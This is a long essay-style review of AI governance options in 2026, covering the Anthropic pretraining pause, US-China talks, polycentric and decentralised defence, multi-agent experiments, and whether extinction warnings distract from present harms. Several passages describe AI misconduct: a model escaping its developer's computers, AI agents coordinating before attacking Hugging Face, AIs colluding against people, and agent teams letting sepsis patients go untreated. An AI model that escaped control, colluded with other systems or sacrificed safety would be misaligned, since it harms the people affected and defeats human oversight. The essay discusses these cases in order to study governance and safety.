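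Investors don't always punish caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day it announced its six-week delay. One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a delay of two years. But Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks, so the announcement was a good test of whether it would risk upsetting investors.

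The other gap is in who takes part. The twenty signatories listed first on the July statement all work for American companies or organisations linked to them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the American leaders are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and he expects risks to become very small if developers and governments make the right choices. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows unless China slows down too. If Lifland is right, the second step of Amodei's plan can only prepare for the third.

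### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

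The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that promise (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In 2024, both governments wrote in their accounts of a meeting that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Those accounts are not a treaty, but each government can quote them to the other.

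None of these announcements limits training, chips or research, or lets either side inspect the other. At most they resemble the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues. The incident channel may be the most valuable part, because it could stop one side from mistaking runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack by the other. It will help only if a government is willing to report incidents as embarrassing as the Hugging Face break-in.

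A wider group of governments is moving more slowly. On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Even if the experts meet their deadline, they will finish in late 2028, more than a year after some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research.

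## Could many independent actors keep the world safe without a central authority?

If enough independent actors paid for good defences, they could probably contain the damage from people who misuse AI and from AI systems only slightly stronger than the rest. They probably couldn't stop a superintelligence far ahead of every other system. Even the best-known advocates of dispersed defence either doubt that such a system is coming or have suggested a central way to slow AI down in case it is.

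### Villages that govern themselves

Much of the case for doing without a central authority rests on the work of Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had preserved a shared resource for centuries without government control or private ownership. Many economists had assumed that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it without one or the other. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the common summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half the fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule.

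Elinor and Vincent Ostrom used the term polycentric governance for rule by many overlapping decision-making bodies, with none in charge of all the others. Different places can try different rules, and a mistake by one body doesn't spread to all the others.

Elinor Ostrom found eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements for managing common resources tended to meet. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that they largely supported her conclusions. AI development meets few of these conditions so far.

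| Ostrom's condition | AI development in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Fairly good at the frontier, where about ten developers matter; impossible for open-weight models |
| Rules fit local circumstances, and those who benefit bear the costs | Poor, since developers take the profit and everyone shares the danger |
| People affected by the rules can help change them | Poor, since a few companies and two governments make most of the decisions |
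| Monitors are users or answer to them | Just beginning: METR has examined Anthropic, but nobody inspects across borders |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences | Almost none between developers |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Almost no means of doing so between countries |
| Governments accept the members' right to make rules | Uncertain, since leading developers face an antitrust suit over a slowdown |
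| Small groups fit inside larger ones | Partial: companies have policies and countries have laws, with little above them |

Governments and companies could fix several of these. The harder problem is that Ostrom's communities learned from their mistakes. One extra cow did little harm, so a small fine was enough, and villagers could change a bad rule the next year. Ostrom and four colleagues warned in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that global problems leave less room for this kind of learning, because there is only one globe to experiment on. Her conditions are therefore a better guide to governing hacking, fraud and accidents, which happen often enough to learn from, than to preventing a catastrophe that could happen only once.

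A global citizens' assembly, as proposed by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, would help give the people affected a say. Its members would be ordinary people chosen by lot, as for a jury. If 1,000 people were drawn from the world's population, about 170 would be Chinese and about 40 American, so most would come from countries with no frontier developer and little to gain from a race. National citizens' assemblies have had mixed results. Ireland's recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum, but the French government weakened or dropped many of the climate measures that its assembly of 150 citizens proposed. A global assembly couldn't force a developer to do anything, but it might make rules set by others more acceptable. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that this acceptance matters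 because an arrangement works only as long as the people in it keep accepting it.

### Defences that don't need everyone

nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen's comparison with fire. People made fire safer through better materials, surveillance and institutions, and left matches much as they were. Narayanan and Kapoor want to treat AI in a similar way. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sort proposals for resilience into four groups:

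- protecting things that society depends on, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research, technical expertise in government and international cooperation
- preparing specific defences, such as early-warning systems, AI tools for defenders and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading power, through open models, competition between developers and more than one regulator

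They expect the first three to help whatever happens to AI, so people who disagree about superintelligence can support them together.

Kapoor and Narayanan find some encouragement in the history of computer security. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recall that early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Programs that find flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to the systems being tested. Defenders can intervene at other points in a biological attack, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies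 that make synthetic DNA, for example, can screen their orders.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of such defences. He set out the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and calls it d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that defence and decentralisation support each other. He says people can govern themselves in small units where defence is easy, but end up at war or under whoever promises to protect them where attack is easy.

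He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because buildings filter their air, cheap devices detect the virus, and 60% of people wear masks or stay home when the devices tell them to. A simple calculation shows how that could work. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filters prevent half of those infections, and 60% of people take precautions that prevent 60% of their remaining ones, each infected person infects

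3 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

others, and the outbreak shrinks, even though 40% of people took no precautions at all.

### More people have to do something

Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the later essay that the drawback of resilience is that it needs action from "a much wider set of actors" than nonproliferation does, and that many decision-makers would have to work together harmoniously. The government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies and warn people of new dangers. Then hospitals, schools, power companies and small businesses have to act on the warnings. A RAND analysis likewise describes roles for everyone from individuals and firms to national governments.

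Resilience therefore changes the coordination problem without removing it. Each actor has to give up much less than a developer would under a moratorium, and the effort can succeed even if some actors don't take part, but there are many thousands of actors and nobody is in charge.

Independent actors are so far falling behind. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and says it must become central. In December, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reported that American operators of critical infrastructure were adopting AI faster than anyone could protect against the risks. A hospital that secures its computers also protects the patients and companies it exchanges data with, but it pays the full cost itself, so it will probably spend too little.

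Buterin suggests holding equipment owners legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to secure their machines, and nobody would need to inspect them all. Few hospitals, for example, could pay for a catastrophe, so the approach would depend heavily on whether insurers agreed to cover them and set sensible conditions.

### Deciding in advance what to do

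Even well-defended organisations can get in each other's way during a crisis. The registry that Mengesha proposes, called the Scenario Response Registry, is meant to prevent this. A public authority would keep it, and it would work like this:

1. An independent panel, whose members change regularly, writes a library of scenarios. In one that Mengesha mentions, a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but can't improve itself.
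2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for each scenario that concerns them. The plan gives the threshold at which they would act, what they would do, and the money and staff they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans, which all follow the same format, and points out gaps and conflicts. The scenarios could be public while the plans stay confidential.
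4. Organisations with good plans get rewards, such as lighter regulation, access to public computing or government contracts. They might also post a bond, which they lose if a threshold is crossed and they don't act.
5. Drills and real incidents show where the plans fail, and the panel updates the library.

In the case of the escaped model, a cloud company might plan to shut down suspicious accounts once the developer confirms the escape, while the developer plans to confirm it only after seeing the cloud company's records. Each plan looks sensible, but together they leave both companies waiting and nobody acting. The registry could reveal this deadlock in an afternoon, whereas discovering it in a real crisis might delay the response by days.

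The authority would convene the others without commanding them, which fits polycentric governance well. But somebody would still have to judge whether a threshold had been crossed before taking a bond, and a national authority could take bonds only from organisations under its laws. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them free to bargain later. A registry would also cover only the response, and Mengesha still thinks prevention matters most for risks to human survival.

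### Would it work against superintelligence?

Defences against misuse work partly because attackers have limited skill, money and time. Suppose an attack has to get past five independent defences that each stop 80% of attempts. About one attempt in 3,000 (0.2^5) will succeed. A group that can try ten times has a 0.3% chance of success. An AI that can try 10,000 times has a 96% chance, and a superintelligence might find one method that defeats all five defences at once.

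Recovery is also harder against a superintelligence, which could watch the repairs and adapt. After a flood or an ordinary hack, the danger recedes while people rebuild. Good defences might still stop weaker systems before anyone built a stronger one, or slow an attack enough for people to notice it, but they don't guarantee survival.

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't design their proposals for this case. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect people to stay in control of AI. They concede that their fourth group of measures, which includes open models, "might make it harder to control a potential superintelligent AI". They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can change its competition policy, but relying on a change of course is risky with open models because nobody can recall published weights.

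Their confidence depends partly on how slowly they expect AI to transform society. Kapoor and colleagues report that when frontier agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers, which suggests there is some time left to build defences. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic suggests there is less time, though both findings could be right.

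Buterin wrote in 2025 that the most compelling objection to his plan was that it might take half a century, while superintelligence could be only a few years away. In response, he proposed making developers and users liable for harm and, if that wasn't enough, preparing a way to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a lock that let them run only if three major international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip, so the bodies couldn't favour one country's chips.

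This brake divides control among three bodies, but any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, so it centralizes power as much as anything in the draft chip treaty. Owners of the roughly 20 million leading AI chips already in use would also have to stop using them or accept some other control.

One way to avoid such machinery is to trust the most careful company to stay ahead. Buterin argues against this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander. Under what Alexander calls Plan C, safety-minded companies would race to build a long lead, then pause and use the lead to make their AI safe. Buterin objects that others who think they are the good side can follow the same plan, and that their racing looks the same from outside. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he prefers to combine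 open access to models and dispersed defences with cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open access would make that oversight harder, for the same reason that it worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Could many AIs keep each other in check?

People facing a superintelligence could get help from other AI systems of similar ability, if they had them. When OpenAI launched in 2015, Sam Altman argued that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. The researcher Eric Drexler has since argued that AI systems with different training, tasks and information would find it hard to conspire, so people could use some of them to check others.

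The argument doesn't require most AIs to be good. If one system tried to seize power, the others might resist simply because they didn't want it to rule them, much as states have formed alliances against a would-be conqueror. With roughly equal abilities and more combined resources, the others should usually win.

Using several different AI models makes the world much safer if the majority can contain a bad minority, but much more dangerous if a single bad system can cause a catastrophe before the others stop it. Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of having dangerous aims. If the whole world uses one model, there is a 10% chance that all AI is dangerous. If the world divides its use equally between five models, the chance that most AI is dangerous falls to 0.9%, but the chance that at least one model is dangerous rises to 41%.

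Defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one opening. AI may design a software repair in minutes or a vaccine in a day, but people still have to install the repair on millions of machines and manufacture the vaccine. Software developers, however, can find flaws before they release a program. The balance could therefore favour defence in computer security and attack in biology, and an AI looking for power would choose the field where attackers have the advantage. AIs may also not stay roughly equal during an intelligence explosion, so the case for relying on many independent actors is strongest if AI improves slowly.

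There may also be fewer independent actors than AI systems. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes tests on groups of nine agents running the same model. To finish all eight of its jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to option A and at least two to option B. When all nine agents saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to A, and no group finished more than six jobs. When each agent saw a different number, nine groups finished all eight jobs. The agents favoured A about equally often in both cases, but those that saw the same number made their mistakes together. A million agents built on a few models might similarly all miss or join the same attack.

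AIs might also cooperate with each other against people. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate before they attacked Hugging Face, but agents may not need to communicate to cooperate. Trivedi and colleagues cite work by Emilio Calvano and others in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. And AIs that restrained each other would have no particular reason to protect people. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland.

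A balance among AIs also wouldn't stop companies from handing control to machines to keep up with their competitors. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the researcher Andrew Critch imagines automated companies that trade mostly with each other and grow too fast and too complex for people to regulate. Eventually they use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No company intends the result, and shutting one down wouldn't help, because a competitor would take its place.

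Critch's story assumes that governments would fail to tax or restrict these companies before losing the power to do so, which is far from certain. Today's companies depend on human customers, and voters sometimes force governments to act. But his central point is sound. The same competition that keeps any one system from taking over also drives everyone in the story to give up control.

### What groups of AI agents do

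Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested how well AI agents manage shared tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice, since they couldn't meet both. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

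Teams let more patients die than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap did not consistently grow with capability.

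The main reason in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to fix a danger they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained less in the news task.

Having agents review each other's code didn't reliably close the gap, nor did telling each agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code.

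*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible result, except for the clinic, where it gives the percentage of urgent patients booked without stranding anyone else.

| Task | One coordinator | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents with the best remedy |
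|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Getting software changes in before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In a fourth task, arranging group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the team did. As budget-sharing teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

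The remedies are the most encouraging evidence for polycentric governance. With no one in charge, the clinic's agents outperformed the coordinator once they all had the same three instructions: don't put urgent patients off with alternatives, act on relevant information whoever provides it, and finish the booking before ending the call. In the budget task, teams improved even when their leader could only give advice. Several independent actors may therefore do well with shared rules or a trusted convener, and Mengesha's registry would provide a little of each.

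These results apply more directly to AIs policing each other than to human institutions. Unlike Ostrom's villagers, the agents had no reputations to protect, no history with each other and no way to punish cheats. The experimenters also wrote the successful rules, whereas states would have to agree on theirs. On the other hand, the comparison makes central control look better than it should, because the coordinator had no interests of its own. Paliskara and colleagues add that agents from different owners will often meet where nobody can appoint a leader, as rival states do.

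## Does concern about superintelligence draw attention from present harms?

Warnings about superintelligence don't seem to make people care less about the harm AI does now. There is less evidence on whether they divert funding or legislation, but governments and donors have kept acting on present harms since the warnings became common. The criticism that these warnings distract from present harms is stronger against particular institutions, and against companies that warn of extinction while resisting regulation of their products.

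### How large are the present harms?

Hackers now leave much of their work to AI agents. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a rise in such attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agents exploit no new weaknesses, but work faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly than people do. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

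The NCSC gave no count of the attacks. Three weeks before its warning, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the number of flaws companies were finding (Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026)).

Japan has better figures, because companies there must report leaks of personal data within days. They reported 303 cases of unauthorised access in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 to about 52. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, but it may include several reports of the same attack, since a breach at one cloud provider can affect many companies. Nippon.com says many of the attackers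 probably used AI, but nobody has published a figure for how many.

The effects of companion chatbots on young people are harder to measure. Several families have sued Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers who used its chatbots. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle some of these suits, which leaves open how far the chatbots were to blame. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and a third said they had an AI companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026), but lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

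An experiment can separate the two explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, and the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they started using AI again. However, 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the result may not apply to teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend.

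Unfair automated decisions can affect far more people than either of these harms, but they are the hardest to see. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination, saying that employers using its screening software had rejected him more than 100 times. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. That figure indicates how many applications a biased tool could affect, but it is not evidence that Workday's software was biased, which the company denies.

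Controlled tests give clearer evidence that such bias is possible. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington had three language models rank real CVs on which they had changed only the names. The models preferred names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. By 2025, the AI Incident Database had recorded over 1,000 cases of actual or near harm of all kinds (Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). It must miss most unfair rejections, because applicants seldom learn why they were turned down.

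### What do the critics say?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the linguist Emily Bender replied with two colleagues that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present". They said the letter ignored exploited workers, fake images and the concentration of power in a few companies, and instead engaged in "fearmongering and AI hype".

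That June, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The paper *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and objects that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A House of Lords committee was more cautious than *Nature*, saying that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, but that nobody could rule out a catastrophe (*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*).

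The critics make three separate claims: that talk of catastrophe diverts public attention from present harms, that it diverts money and legislators' time, and that it serves the companies that spread it. None of these depends on whether superintelligence is really dangerous, because a warning's accuracy doesn't determine whether it distracts people.

### Do readers stop caring about present harms?

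*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim about public attention. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI.

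The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms. The adjusted P value measures how easily chance could have produced the result, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
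| Is AI capable of causing them? | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large would their impact be? | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large would their impact be? | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, and the other is a drop in perceived impact in May. Most are small enough to be chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would have seemed significant by luck alone, so they adjusted their P values. The adjustment also makes a real effect easier to miss, which matters when the conclusion is that there was no effect. The drop in May would have counted as significant without the adjustment, but it did not recur in the larger experiment in June. Whatever they had read, people considered AI more capable of causing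 immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from this study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, while real readers see such stories for years. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time for debate. And Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public, not legislators or donors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise says their result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

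Superintelligence and present harms could compete directly for news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines in which alarmist stories about AI often had existential themes. But we can't tell from a count of headlines whether editors would otherwise have printed stories about present harms, such as biased software, or about something unrelated, such as a new phone.

### Do the same people worry about both?

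Most polls can't show whether concern about superintelligence draws attention from present harms, because they publish only the total for each worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll that June, 43% were concerned that it could end the human race. If both polls describe the same public, between 14% and 43% of Americans had both worries. People who feared extinction could therefore have been much less likely than others to worry about jobs, or all of them could have worried about jobs too.

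*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 dangers ranging from bias to extinction. The voters generally considered the dangers likelier and more serious than the experts did, which suggests that some people are more worried about AI in general. But Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups, so people do not treat them as a single fear. Their experiments are better evidence than any of these surveys because they show that raising one worry did not consistently lower the other.

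Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to win attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that they have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture the danger affecting them personally. Concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public engagement with AI risks, so the paper is campaign advice as well as research. If its argument is right, people who fear superintelligence have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

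### Have money and laws gone elsewhere?

Nobody keeps full accounts of what donors and governments spend on each kind of harm, but the available figures don't suggest that present harms have lost their funding. Open Philanthropy, then the largest donor to work on catastrophic AI risk, spent roughly $46 million on it in 2023. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on how AI affects matters such as work, education and democracy. The two figures cover different years and define their subjects differently, so they don't give a reliable ratio of spending on the two kinds of harm.

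If a donor hadn't funded research on superintelligence, the money might have gone to fighting malaria rather than biased software. The critics' case is stronger for people's time than for money. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". A student who spends a career on superintelligence can't spend it working to reduce unfair hiring, though nobody has measured how many would have chosen that instead.

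Concern about catastrophe did not prevent several recent US laws on AI's present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models, but signed 17 other AI bills within about a month, on subjects such as faked images. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they plan to handle catastrophic risks, and two weeks later SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

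The European Union's proposed delay to some of its AI rules is a better example for the critics, though concern about superintelligence doesn't seem to have caused it. Most of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers present uses such as hiring, credit and policing, while a smaller part covers general-purpose models and the large-scale risks of the most capable ones. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Three months later, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on hiring and similar uses until December 2027, citing unfinished technical standards and the burden on business.

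The UK provides the clearest case of an institution turning away from one present harm. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, which can lead to unfair decisions, or on freedom of speech. The institute still covered hacking, and at the same time it set up a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child abuse.

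### Do the warnings help AI companies?

Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. The warning can also shift attention from what a company has done to what a machine might do. The review of research on how people see AI makes the related point that describing AI as an independent agent can hide the human decisions behind it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that poorer countries may pay for the resulting investment, and cites Kenya as a place where online misinformation was a problem before today's chatbots.

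*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through this argument step by step and doubts that the warnings caused the investment. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have produced both the investment and the fear. Companies also have reason to care about immediate harms that damage their brands. But the paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from such harms.

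There is some evidence that AI companies have warned about extinction while resisting rules on their current products. In May 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license powerful AI and signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. *Time* reported in June that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to weaken parts of the AI Act, including rules that might have treated its general-purpose models as high-risk. Altman could have been sincere about extinction and still have wanted fewer rules for ChatGPT. Either way, legislators shouldn't assume that a company that asks for one kind of rule will accept others.

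Fear of extinction doesn't seem to have drawn much of the companies' own effort away from present harms. If it had, we would expect them to have good plans for preventing extinction, but when the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in mid-2025, none got more than a D for such planning, Grey and Segerie report. The institute is a demanding judge, since preventing extinction is part of its mission, but its grades suggest that the companies talked about the danger without putting much effort into preventing it.

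Other people in the industry profit from dismissing the danger. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show which side is right.

### The opposite complaint

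Some people who fear a catastrophe think attention to present harms has slowed preparation for it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for important decisions. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit concentrated on extreme risks, but the agenda of the Paris summit in February 2025 also covered jobs, culture, energy use and investment. Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

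This complaint has the same weakness as the one it answers. Large companies lobbied hard against SB 1047, and Newsom might have vetoed it even if nobody had mentioned other harms. The French president used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. People worried about bias and people worried about extinction both had less influence there than people who wanted growth.

The two groups have sometimes recognised this. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, which would have threatened laws on chatbots and hiring as well as on frontier models. Child-safety groups, civil rights groups and people worried about superintelligence all opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

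Their interests also overlap because present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI already in use can weaken a society's ability to deal with nuclear war, pandemics or dangerous AI, for instance by spreading false information or making rival states more suspicious of each other. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and does not estimate the effect's size.

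Computer security is the clearest example of a shared interest. The NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it has seen. A hospital that repairs its known weaknesses is harder to break into, both for a criminal with a cheap open model and for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, at least while such systems rely on the same weaknesses. Other measures address only one concern, such as audits of hiring software for present harms or caps on training compute for superintelligence, so each group still needs its own rules.

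## Which should come first when effort is limited?

Measures that reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe should come first, because they are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. Beyond those, trying to prevent superintelligence can be worth the effort even if one counts only people alive today. But that depends on whether the particular attempt has a realistic chance of success, which is very hard to estimate.

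### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who want to do as much good as possible with limited money often compare problems in three ways. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work already goes into it. Tractability is how much of the problem a given additional effort can be expected to solve. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

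(good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more spending) × (% more spending per extra dollar)

The last factor measures neglectedness. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% on a problem that gets $10 million a year, but by only 0.1% on one that gets $1 billion.

Suppose an effort has a one in 10,000 chance of making an international agreement succeed, and success would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Together these cut the risk by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

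1/10,000 × 1/100 × 8 billion = 8,000

For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that spending $5,000 on bed nets could save a life from malaria (Thorstad 2023, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*). At that price, the effort does more good than spending the same amount on bed nets if it costs less than $40 million. The table shows what happens if one or both numbers are a hundred times smaller.

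| Chance of making the agreement succeed | Cut in risk if it succeeds | Expected lives saved | Cost of saving as many with bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 percentage point | 8,000 | $40 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 percentage point | 80 | $400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points | 80 | $400,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 percentage points | 0.8 | $4,000 |

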